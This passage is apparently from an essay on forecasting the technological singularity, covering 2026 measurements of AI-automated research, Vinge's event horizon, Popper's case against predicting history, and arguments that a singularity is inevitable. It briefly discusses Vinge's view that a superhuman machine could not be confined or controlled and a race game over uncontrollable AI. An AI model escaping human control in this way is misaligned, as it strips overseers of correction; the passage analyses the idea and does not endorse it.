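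Both statements may be true. If ideas get harder to find, a company needs more and more research just to keep its index rising steadily, and AI may now be supplying the extra research. AI could then be a major cause of progress without making progress faster. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind, or have meant something broader by self-improvement. An interview is weaker evidence than an index, but Google DeepMind chose its index itself.

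On 20 November, METR published a broader set of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on skills that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, meaning at a steady percentage rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an earlier METR update, had estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. If both accounts are right, growth sped up once and then held roughly steady. The post attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error on which companies were rapidly spending more. It predicted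 that growth would slow once this training took up a sizeable part of companies' computing power, because they could not keep raising its share.

None of this yet shows whether r is above or below 1, because progress should speed up during automation in either case. If a company's AI systems come to do as much useful research as its human staff, research effort doubles and progress accelerates whatever r is. The difference appears only once little human work is left to automate and further acceleration has to come from the improvements themselves.

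| Evidence from 2026 | What should follow if r is above 1 | What should follow if r is below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August | Progress keeps accelerating even after Claude's share approaches 100% | Progress speeds up while the share rises, then slows |
| METR found progress at Anthropic about twice as fast | The multiple keeps growing without a matching increase in computing power | The multiple levels off or falls back |
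| Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up | The index bends upwards as fewer changes need a person, and goes on bending | Any upward bend ends once automation is complete |
| Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement with recent gains | Each model shortens the wait for the next equal gain | Equal gains take longer again unless the company adds chips or staff |
| Time horizons kept growing exponentially | The doubling time shrinks, and goes on shrinking once automation is complete | Any shrinking of the doubling time stops, and it lengthens if computing power grows more slowly |

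Computing power complicates every row because companies have been adding chips all along. If they keep doing so, progress can remain exponential for years even with an r below 1. To isolate the feedback, companies would have to compare gains from equal amounts of computing power before and after AI took over a given part of the research.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR as finding no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR, which saw some of the relevant data, confirms that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before the report was made public. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other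 AI developers move faster.

Output that is easy to count can also mislead. In a discussion of Kwa's post on what Anthropic's growing code output implies, one commenter calculates that if researchers used to spend half their time on things other than coding, and each piece of code still needs as much of that other work, code output can at most double. A larger increase must mean that each piece of code now needs less of that work, or that much of the extra code is worth little. Another reader suggests that teams now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

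The work that AI does worst may matter most. According to Newsroom America, METR's November measurements found that AI models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction calls for similar judgement, which is hard to train because nobody can quickly check whether a choice was good. If people still have to make these choices, they will limit how fast research goes, however many chips a company buys.

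## Whether anyone can forecast an unpredictable future

Every estimate of r is partly a guess about research that nobody has done yet. How hard the next ideas will be to find depends on what they are, which nobody can know before finding them. Two arguments extend this problem into a general limit on forecasting, but they differ on whether a singularity itself can be forecast. According to Vinge's event horizon thesis, people cannot predict what happens once minds smarter than theirs exist, which is why he expected a break. Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, argued in 1957 that people cannot predict the course of history at all. If he was right, nobody can forecast a singularity.

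### Predicting a mind smarter than one's own

Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. By his account, which Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* reproduces, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." By the time of Vinge's 1993 paper, he thought that science fiction writers in general were coming up against "an opaque wall across the future". The reasoning behind the wall usually takes its example from chess:

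1. Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger player could make the same moves, and would then be just as strong.
2. People are, by assumption, weaker than the minds in question.
3. So people cannot predict exactly what those minds will do.
4. So people cannot predict the future once those minds are shaping it.

The argument is sound as far as step 3, with two small qualifications. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue's program could in principle work out its next move by hand, but it would take far longer than a game of chess, so speed has to count as part of strength. Arbital also makes an exception for very simple games. In noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so no opponent can surprise them by playing better.

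People can know where their foresight ends without knowing what lies past that point. This is a reply to the objection that step 4 looks self-defeating, because saying that nobody can predict anything about the world after 2045 is itself a prediction about that world. Meteorologists, for example, know that forecasts of a particular day's weather lose most of their value beyond about two weeks, because small errors in today's measurements keep growing. They also know that January in Chicago will be colder than July, so the limit applies to some questions about the weather and not to others.

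Vinge can therefore forecast a limit to foresight without contradicting himself. On the strong version of his thesis, though, he cannot forecast anything beyond that limit, yet in 1993 he forecast that progress would become much more rapid and that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived. Even the expectation that people would find the new world bewildering is a forecast about what lies beyond the limit. A superhuman mind that wanted people to feel secure could publish a timetable of its plans and keep to it, and people would then foresee events better than they do now. Whether the future becomes harder to predict therefore depends on what the smarter minds want, and on the strong thesis nobody can know that.

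The best reply to step 4 also comes from chess. In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky examines what it means for him to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better player than some lesser grandmaster. His own chess is too weak to tell the two apart move by move, so he would guess the same next move for either of them, but he expects Kasparov to win the game. He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will reach the airport, because he knows his friend wants to get there and trusts his friend to find the way.

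Arbital illustrates the point with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose that Deep Blue has twenty legal moves, and that a spectator who has no idea which it will choose gives each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks one of the twenty at random. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but Deep Blue will probably win and RandomBlue will probably lose. If Deep Blue makes a move that looked unlikely, its opponent should expect to do worse than before, because the move probably has an advantage the opponent missed. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, so its opponent should expect to do better.

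This shows that unpredictable actions can lead to a predictable outcome, but only where people know the goal. The rules of chess set the goal and limit the possible results to a win, a loss or a draw. Nobody has such a list for history. Arbital suggests that some forecasts are possible even when the goal is unknown. Someone who found an alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables could guess that it moved energy efficiently, without knowing what the energy was for. By the same reasoning, people might expect a superhuman mind to gather energy and materials whatever it wanted. That would be useful to know, but it leaves out nearly everything people would like to know about living alongside such a mind.

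Hal Finney, a computer scientist, argued on the Extropians email list (1998) that people might foresee more than this. People often say that a superhuman mind would be to humans as humans are to insects. Finney pointed out that insects predict the parts of human behaviour that matter to them rather well. Butterflies avoid large animals, some of which would catch them, while fleas and cockroaches thrive in human company. So people might foresee a few simple and important things about much smarter minds. The comparison is less comforting than Finney made it, because insects got their instincts from natural selection over many generations, as those with bad instincts died, whereas people would be meeting superhuman minds for the first time.

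Vinge retreated from the strong thesis when he replied to comments on the singularity that Hanson collected from more than a dozen writers in 1998. Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher minds at least in general terms. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He claimed instead that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", although his intuition still favoured the stronger version. He could now imagine a superhuman mind whose conscious part was hardly deeper than a person's but whose unconscious machinery was vastly more capable, so that it would resemble a person with extraordinarily good hunches.

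After Vinge said this, the remaining disagreement was about timing. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) observed that most thoughtful people would accept that their descendants could produce both superhuman machines and a barely imaginable world, given a billion years. Vinge's radical claim was that the machines would arrive within a few decades and transform the world a few years later. The milder thesis therefore gives no separate reason to expect a sudden break. It describes how a break would seem to onlookers if research sped up enough, and the case for such a speedup has to come from evidence about research. Bostrom had already proposed in an email that people call the limit to prediction "the horizon" and keep "singularity" for the acceleration, which might be partly predictable.

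### Planning for a singularity that never comes

In February 2007 Vinge gave a talk titled *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* in a series on long-term thinking. He began by saying that people can no more imagine events after a singularity than a flatworm can imagine opera, so long-term thinking in such a future is almost by definition impractical. He still considered a singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but he spent the rest of the talk on futures without one, looking tens of thousands of years ahead.

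Planning for a future without a singularity is sensible even if that future is the less likely one. Suppose a singularity has an 80% chance of happening, and no plan made today would have any foreseeable effect after it. A plan that would save a thousand lives in a future without a singularity is then worth two hundred expected lives. The expected value of every other long-term plan also falls by four-fifths, so their ranking stays the same. Long-term plans do become less valuable relative to plans that produce their benefits next year.

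The calculation only works if people cannot foreseeably influence what happens after a singularity, and Vinge didn't believe that. In 1993 he compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can set off, and hoped that people could choose starting conditions that made the outcome less hostile to them. In his 1998 replies he said that if superhuman minds were going to arrive gradually, speculating about them was a matter of life and death. Even in the 2007 talk he said that settlements in space would probably matter after a singularity too. In each case he assumed that some present actions make some later outcomes more likely. Anyone who rejects that assumption has no reason to try to steer the singularity.

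In Vinge's main scenario for how the singularity could fail to happen, which he calls the Age of Failed Dreams, nobody works out how to write the necessary software. Larger and larger projects fail spectacularly. Customers stop wanting faster chips because they cannot make use of them, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends without having met a physical barrier. By 2040, elderly nerds are asking why the singularity never happened. In 1998 he had imagined a rule that would explain such failures, under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Under that rule, making a computer a million times more powerful would give only six times the boost of making it ten times more powerful.

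Vinge also named early signs that would show people which future they were in. If programmers went on specifying what their systems did in deterministic detail, he would bet on failure. If they turned to unpredictable methods borrowed from biology, he thought a singularity was likely, and that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in biological terms. Fourteen years later, in 2012, a neural network, a kind of program loosely modelled on the brain, won a leading image recognition contest by a wide margin, and engineers now train the leading AI models instead of specifying their behaviour line by line. Demand for chips has also risen. The forecast was vague but good, and Vinge did not need to know how anyone would build the networks to make it. His expectation of a singularity did not presuppose the shape of the future, because he had said what would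 change his mind.

Vinge could not predict the future even when he assumed there would be no singularity. He sketched three scenarios. In one, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War returns and may end civilisation. In another, population gently declines and everyone becomes prosperous. In the third, which he found much more plausible than the prosperous one, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. He kept answering his own questions about these futures with "Who knows?", and blamed a lack of experience. Doctors learned which habits damage the heart by following thousands of people in Framingham, Massachusetts, but humanity has only one history to observe. He proposed settling space so that, over thousands of years, there would be dozens or hundreds of separate human histories to compare.

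### Popper's case against predicting history

Popper thought that having only one history was fatal to any science of where history is going. His target was historicism, the doctrine that history follows laws from which its future course can be predicted. By 1935 he had worked out most of his case, but it showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he announced a refutation, which naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, gives in outline:

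1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of historical development that supports predictions.
5. So historicism, which aims at such a theory, collapses.

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives Thomas Malthus as an example. Malthus reasoned from the science of his day that a growing population would run out of food, but he could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control. McDonough's other example is Karl Marx, whose books added to what people knew. Capitalists could read his account of how capitalism would fall and change their practices to prevent it.

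The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Popper thought it convincing in itself, because people cannot know today what they will only know tomorrow. He also claimed a formal proof, published much later, that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, if a computer could say on Monday what it will have worked out by Friday, it would already have worked it out on Monday. Popper inferred that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. Vinge's thesis attributes the unpredictability to a gap in intelligence, but Popper's argument doesn't require one. Even a society of superhuman minds could not foresee its own discoveries. It might still foresee those of slower minds, because the proof covers only a predictor's own results.

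If Popper was right, the singularity cannot be the point at which history becomes unpredictable, because history is already unpredictable. Defenders of the event horizon thesis would have to say that history becomes less predictable, for example that experts who could once forecast some things ten years ahead can forecast them only a few months ahead.

Popper accepted some forecasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will follow") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). Science mostly makes conditional predictions. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and Popper thought modern society was none of these. A forecaster of a singularity can fairly reply that astronomers assume a structure too, but the solar system keeps behaving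 in the same way, and astronomers have watched it do so many times.

Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A law describes what happens whenever certain conditions hold, while a trend is a fact about what happened in one place over one period, and it can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. He named technical progress as one of the trends that historicists mistake for laws. Moore's law and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns are both trends in this sense, despite their names. Popper accepted that trends exist and are useful to know about, but he thought a trend needed an explanation before anyone could rely on it.

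By these standards, Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity is an unconditional prophecy, while Good's and Chalmers's arguments are conditional. Good described what would follow if someone built an ultraintelligent machine, and Chalmers qualified every premise with the condition that no defeater intervenes. Popper's objection to prophecy therefore does not apply to these two arguments. They still need something like a law to connect the condition to the result, and Chalmers's proportionality thesis is a conjecture for which he had little evidence.

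The philosopher Mark Silcox applied Popper's ideas to the singularity in *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*. Popper had distinguished prophecies of events that people cannot prevent, such as a typhoon, from technological predictions, such as how to build a shelter that will withstand one. Silcox places speculation about the singularity between the two, because people regard the singularity both as a product of human ingenuity and as a sign of the permanent limits of human reason. His description fits engineers who make technological predictions when they estimate how much better a model will get with ten times the computing power, but who also say that a singularity is coming, as if they could not prevent something they are building.

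Silcox then discusses fiction by Iain M. Banks and Bruce Sterling, and concludes that imagining life among superior AIs requires more scepticism about people's understanding of their own history than even Popper allowed. That scepticism would also weaken the case for a singularity, because people who understand their history poorly have less reason to trust a pattern they find in it.

Popper's critics have attacked his account of his opponents as well as his logic. In *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, Marcuse (1959) complained that he often could not tell who had held the theories that Popper so efficiently destroyed, and he called the announced collapse of historicism premature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hudelson's 1980 reply that Popper never showed laws of social development to be impossible, and that Marx did not confuse trends with laws in the way Popper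 suggests. Whether or not Marcuse's complaint was fair in 1959, it would be hard to make on Kurzweil's behalf, because Kurzweil plotted the history of life and technology on one curve, called the pattern a law, and used it to predict dates.

McDonough defends Popper's argument as a refutation of Marx but not of Oswald Spengler, the German author of *The Decline of the West*. Spengler claimed to grasp the destiny of civilisations by a kind of intuition, whereas Popper's second premise covers only rational and scientific methods. A forecaster of a singularity could avoid Popper's argument in the same way, by saying that the forecast is a feeling about where history is heading. But the forecaster would then have to give up the growth curves and the estimates of r, and would have no reasons to give anyone who doesn't share the feeling.

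### Foreseeing a discovery without its content

A more damaging objection is that Popper's second premise is true only because of how he uses words. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that he defined future knowledge as what people don't know yet. By that definition nobody has any of it now, but this doesn't show that there will be any, or that people today can't predict what their successors will believe. In the article's analogy, a professor tells his students that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. His reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

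The objection defeats Popper's claim to have refuted historicism by logic alone, but it does less damage to his conclusion. The article concedes that past discoveries took people by surprise and that more surprises are likely. Popper's argument therefore survives as a generalisation from experience, which makes its conclusion probable rather than certain. Ironically, this version relies on a forecast from a trend, since it assumes that discoveries will go on surprising people and changing history as they have in the past.

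The same article mentions, without relying on it, that people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television with no idea how to make it. Insurers similarly predict how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Moore's law roughly held for decades, through a long series of inventions that Gordon Moore could not have described in advance. Popper's argument rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but people may still be able to foresee that someone will make it, or how fast discoveries of its kind will come.

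This is the chess reply again, with researchers in place of Kasparov, and it has the same weakness. Kasparov can win because winning positions exist, and researchers can find a better way to design AI only if there is one. Someone who predicts an intelligence explosion doesn't need to know what the improvements will be, but does need to assume that enough of them exist and that machines can reach them quickly.

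The Riemann hypothesis is a good test of Popper's premise because mathematicians knew for so long exactly what they were looking for. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859, but nobody had a proof until November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released one that he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Some consequences were known in advance. In 1901 Helge von Koch worked out how closely the count of prime numbers would follow a known formula if the hypothesis was true. But mathematicians still lacked the proof itself, which under Popper's premise nobody could have had in advance.

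Forecasts of when the proof would come, and of what machines would contribute, did much worse. The mathematician Carl Ludwig Siegel recalled that around 1920 David Hilbert told an audience he might live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved. The youngest people in the room might see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, Hilbert said, but nobody there would live to see a proof that 2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Hilbert was one of the greatest mathematicians alive and the three problems were precisely stated, but he misjudged which was the hardest. The transcendence proof came in 1930, Fermat's in the 1990s and Riemann's in 2026, the reverse of the order he expected.

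In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years, but none did. In 1976 a computer helped to prove that four colours are enough for any map, but it did so by checking cases that people had set out for it. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved 58 years after the deadline. More recent forecasters made the opposite mistake. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the researchers gave AI at least an even chance of managing most of a list of 39 tasks within ten years. They expected long-standing problems in mathematics to take longer, but one of the most famous, the Riemann hypothesis, took about three years.

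A single early success does not refute an estimate of even odds, which allows some chance of success before the date. But the Riemann hypothesis was not an isolated surprise, because OpenAI also improved the limit for matrix multiplication in 2026. Simon and Newell were right that computers would do important mathematics, but wrong about the timing by decades. The researchers in the survey knew far more about AI and were wrong in the other direction. These few well-known cases are not a fair sample of forecasts, but they suggest that informed people can foresee the kind of thing machines will discover much better than when they will discover it.

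A forecast without a date is easier to get right partly because no deadline can prove it wrong. If computers had still proved nothing important by 2100, a believer could have kept waiting. In his 1998 replies, Vinge recalled suggesting a more testable sign, that after a singularity any goal people could state would be attainable, provided they could measure success objectively. A proof that a computer can check is one of the most measurable goals. But reaching one such goal doesn't show that all of them are attainable, and Vinge conceded at the time that some clear goals are not.

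The Riemann hypothesis is also a favourable case for forecasters because they already know the question. Many of the discoveries that changed history most answered questions that nobody had asked beforehand. In 1890 no physicist could have estimated when someone would split the atomic nucleus, because physicists didn't know that atoms had one. Some of the inventions that would decide whether machines can keep improving themselves may also answer questions that nobody has asked yet. Popper's premise is most convincing for such inventions, and a good record of forecasting answers to known questions does little to weaken it.

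### Ignorance about a future without a singularity

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper said that his argument ruled out predictions only to the extent that the growth of knowledge might affect them. This is a narrower claim than that of the journalist Samuel Brittan, whom the publisher, Routledge, quotes as saying that the book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology". But a singularity is supposed to come from the growth of knowledge, so Popper's argument clearly applies to forecasts of one, and also to forecasts that there will never be one.

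Anyone confident that machines will never design much better machines is predicting what future researchers will fail to discover. Thorstad's argument that ideas get harder to find rests on trends in drug, crop and chip research, which are good evidence about research so far. A new method that made the next thousand ideas easier to find would break those trends, and on Popper's view nobody can say now whether such a method will be found. Nor can anyone say whether a newly discovered obstacle will stop progress in AI altogether. An economist who expects growth of 2% or 3% a year to continue for the rest of the century makes a less dramatic forecast than Kurzweil, but also assumes that no discovery will break the trend.

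Vinge took the possibility that no singularity would happen more seriously than many of his followers did. In a September 1998 post to the Extropians email list, he ranked a very fast takeoff as the most likely scenario and, second, a future with no singularity because nobody ever learned to manage the complexity of software. In his replies to Hanson's contributors, he imagined someone in 2050 who has to write an essay on why it was obvious all along that no singularity could happen, and he was sure that most analysts would by then say it had been obvious. If a singularity had happened by 2050, an essayist could explain with equal confidence why that had been obvious.

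Popper's argument does not make the two forecasts equally likely. "No singularity by 2050" is compatible with steady growth, stagnation, nuclear war and a worldwide ban on AI, while "a singularity in 2045" requires one kind of event in one year. The vaguer forecast can come true in more ways, so a sceptic can reasonably start with more confidence in it. This advantage shrinks if the believer predicts only that some sort of singularity will happen in the next few centuries, as Chalmers did.

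The argument also has less force over short periods. A forecast in December 2026 that the world economy will not be doubling every month by next spring relies almost entirely on what people already know about factories, power stations and shipping. No discovery would let people rebuild them all in time. The same confidence about 2045 would depend on nineteen years of research that nobody has done yet. Davidson and Houlden's wide range for r comes from past research on software. Even if they had measured the past perfectly and narrowed the range to a single number, the next important idea could still change it.

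## Claims that the singularity is inevitable

Some writers think that uncertainty about future discoveries hardly matters, because a singularity will come whatever any one researcher finds or any one government decides. They claim that a singularity is inevitable, which is a stronger claim than that it is possible or likely. An inevitable event, such as an eclipse, is one that people could not prevent even if they tried. A healthy person will almost certainly eat something tomorrow, but this is not inevitable because the person could choose to fast.

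Over long periods, a likely event is easy to mistake for an inevitable one. If a singularity has a 2% chance of happening in any given year, the chance that it happens is 18% within ten years, 64% within fifty and 98% within two hundred. But if a treaty cut the yearly chance to 0.1%, the chance within two hundred years would fall to 18%. Anyone who calls the event inevitable has to explain why nobody could lower the yearly chance.

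### Vinge's argument from competition

The best-known explanation comes from Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a version of his paper for the NASA symposium. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People can, in principle, build machines with superhuman intelligence.
2. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
3. Because the advantage is so attractive, a government that forbids an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first.
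4. So if superhuman machines are feasible, someone will build them.

Vinge claimed that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. But he left open whether a singularity could happen. Some researchers at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain.

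Steps 2 and 3 make a good case against a ban by one country. They are much weaker against a ban that all the main competitors adopt and can verify, because then no competitor gives up the lead by holding back. Vinge did not explain why terrified governments could not agree on such a ban.

His view of the machines also undermines the second step. He argued that people could not confine a superhuman machine, and that it would be no more their tool than people are the tools of rabbits. A government that believed this would see little advantage in building one first. Vinge could answer that each improvement along the way brings its own advantage. Each slightly better machine would help its owners win more contracts and battles, so competitors may build a superhuman one without ever deciding to. He did expect its arrival to surprise even the researchers who built it. On this reading, the singularity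 is inevitable only if nobody can tell when to stop improving the machines.

A simple game shows how much depends on control. Two countries each decide whether to build superhuman AI, and the table gives one country's score for each result.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Build** | 5 if the builder can control the AI, 3 if it probably can't | 2 |

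If the builder can control the AI, building scores higher whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore build and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. Only an agreement they can enforce would get them to hold back. If the builder probably can't control the AI, each country does best by doing what its rival does. It should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival building is below one in three, and build if it thinks the chance is higher. Whether the two countries race then depends on whether they expect each other to build.

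Vinge also wrote that "we are the initiators" and that people can still choose the starting conditions. This is consistent with inevitability, since people might be able to influence how the singularity happens even if they can't prevent it. However, his reasoning suggests that they have little choice. He thought that any built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour machines without them. By that logic, people can choose safer starting conditions only where safety barely reduces a machine's capability.

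### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini note that Vinge's 1983 article left out competition, which he added to his argument only in 1993. They suggest adding a "competition explosion" to the intelligence and speed explosions that Chalmers described. They also divide the debate into transformationalists, who expect AI to transform society, and skeptics, who don't, with a strong and a weak variant of each.

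| | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Transformationalists** | A transformation is likely, but it depends on conditions that may fail (Bostrom) | A transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil, Suleyman) |
| **Skeptics** | Long-range forecasting is legitimate, but the transformationalists use the wrong model (Modis) | Machines cannot be intelligent (the philosopher John Searle), or forecasts this long are not worth making (the economist Daron Acemoglu) |

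According to Fisher and Severini, the camps divide over three non-technical questions. The first is whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and whether people could recognise one. The second is what time frame suits a technological prediction. Kurzweil starts from the Big Bang, while Acemoglu refuses to look more than ten years ahead. The third is whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks. If they do, the result is a singularity; if the two keep pace, growth is steady; and if bottlenecks outpace innovations, technology stagnates. Fisher and Severini think science cannot prove an answer to any of these questions, and they want governments to consult historians, philosophers and political theorists as well as computer scientists.

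This seems right about the time frame, but the third question, whether innovations outpace bottlenecks, is more technical than they allow. It is close to asking whether r, the returns to research, is above 1, and economists have estimated r from data. The estimates are poor, but better data would improve them. On the first question, a machine that designs better chips will speed up research whether or not Searle would call it intelligent.

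They criticize the strong transformationalists most harshly. They argue that Kurzweil began with a pattern in computer hardware and ended by treating it as the purpose of the universe, with the singularity as humanity's "destiny". The criticism is fair, since "destiny" is Kurzweil's own word. But his figures for calculations per dollar don't depend on a cosmic purpose, so a reader can accept them and still reject the claim about destiny.

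Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, does not appeal to cosmic purposes in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023). Fisher and Severini find that he sometimes treats exponential growth as a built-in property of technology and sometimes attributes it to demand, falling costs and the incentives of inventors. They conclude that he has turned "technology" into a giant living out its own fate. This criticism is less fair, because demand and incentives are ordinary causes that can be tested against evidence. Suleyman also ends the book with ten steps for containing the technology, which would be pointless if nothing could alter its course.

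Fisher and Severini give a good reason to distrust the dates in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and took his dates from surveys of experts, but Fisher and Severini suspect that many of those experts had absorbed the same ideas. They note that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who made the polls, and that only 31% of the people approached for the more recent survey replied. This criticism doesn't affect most of the book, which argues about what would follow if people built a superintelligence. It also doesn't show that Bostrom thinks the singularity is inevitable. Fisher and Severini themselves report that in 2009 he said a "posthuman" future depended on two conditions, that present trends continue and that superintelligence is feasible, and that neither was guaranteed.

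Their most important claim is that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. This is the second version of the game above, where expecting a race is enough to start one. For example, in a 2015 email that later came out in a lawsuit, Altman told Musk that stopping the development of AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. They launched OpenAI that December. Still, companies also build AI because they expect to sell it, and they would do so even if they thought a government could stop them. The email shows that the belief can lead people to start a competitor, but it doesn't show how much slower the race would be without that belief.

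### Whether technology has a course of its own

Vinge's argument relied on rivalry between people. Technological determinism makes the stronger claim that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, states this view unusually bluntly in its recent *The future of AI is already written*. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and argues that banning some technologies and pursuing others can only delay the outcome. In its view, people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose, because they discover the "tech tree" rather than design it.

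There is evidence for part of the claim that a singularity is inevitable, namely that a technology can arrive without any particular inventor. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. If Bell had gone into another line of work, the telephone would probably have arrived at about the same time. Farming also began independently in several parts of the world.

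Even when an invention is likely, its form isn't settled. Most nuclear power stations use water-cooled reactors partly because the US Navy had already developed that design for submarines. *Human agency at stake* describes a similar reply to Mechanize, that determinism leaves room for historical accidents and that the branches of the tech tree spread apart instead of converging. In *Water Above the Ocean*, keller accepts the label "technodeterminist" and thinks that how a society produces goods predicts a great deal about it, but complains that Mechanize offers no evidence for its further claim that a largely automated world would turn out well.

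Other critics deny that people have so little control. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply published by the Cosmos Institute, Drago argues that people have steered technology before, and he wants an AI equivalent of renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar panels for decades before they could compete on price, and the panels became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s. For anyone worried about the climate, getting cheap solar power twenty years sooner was what mattered, even if a determinist could say that physics had made it possible all along and subsidies only sped it up. Kulveit adds that humanity may not always be as badly coordinated as it is now, and that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose which technologies to develop and in what order.

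Determinism is hard to test once its defenders concede that barriers cause delay. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Anyone who thinks bans only delay a technology can call this a delay, and could still do so in 2100. Counting every successful restraint as a delay gives the same answer whatever happens, so it presupposes the shape of the future. A determinist could avoid this by saying how long a ban would have to hold before it counted as a success.

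People who believe the singularity is inevitable also tend to treat that prediction as advice. jodi7768's *The inevitability fetish* separates three claims about AI that people run together: that nobody can stop it, that nobody should stop it, and that everyone should build and spread it as fast as possible. Nobody can prevent death, for example, but doctors still postpone it and hardly anyone wants to hasten it. The post also points out that knowing something is inevitable doesn't help people predict the shape it will take.

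### How Moore's law helped to make itself true

A forecast can help cause the event it predicts. People with the power to bring the event about come to believe a published forecast and invest accordingly, and their investment produces the event. This success then gives the next forecast more authority. Moore's law is the standard example, though its history is more complicated.

Mollick (2006) describes how Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, drew a line through five points in 1965 and predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. He was plotting the number that made each component cheapest. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to about two years, partly because he expected a new kind of memory chip to use up the gains from clever design. That chip failed, and growth slowed sooner than he had predicted. Moore later said he didn't think anybody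 was planning their business around the 1975 forecast.

The law gained its authority after that. In 1977 Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, reprinted Moore's graph in two widely read articles. Moore had plotted only chips close to the limit of what was possible, and he had found none from 1965 to 1968. Noyce left this out, so his readers saw what looked like unbroken growth. Mollick argues that Moore's law was a series of laws, each revised to suit its period, and that the revisions made it look like one accurate prediction. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months.

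By the 1990s the chip industry was using Moore's law to plan. Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps* describes a 1992 workshop in Texas, chaired by Moore, where about 200 people from companies, universities and government set out what chip-making would need for the next fifteen years. Many organisations used the resulting roadmap to plan their research and rank their investments. For the 1994 edition, the planners assumed that chips would keep becoming four times as complex every three years. Many experts doubted this, but the planners kept the assumption because nobody could agree on a slower rate.

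A shared timetable is valuable in the semiconductor industry because a new generation of chips needs new etching machines, materials and design software at the same time. A company that spends years on an etching machine loses money if nobody else is ready to use it. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) makes the same point about Intel, which could keep up with Moore's law only if other companies supplied the right materials and equipment. According to the paper, Moore and his associates promoted the law and set up the roadmaps to guide the direction and pace of the whole industry. Moore himself said that the law had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry" (quoted in van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

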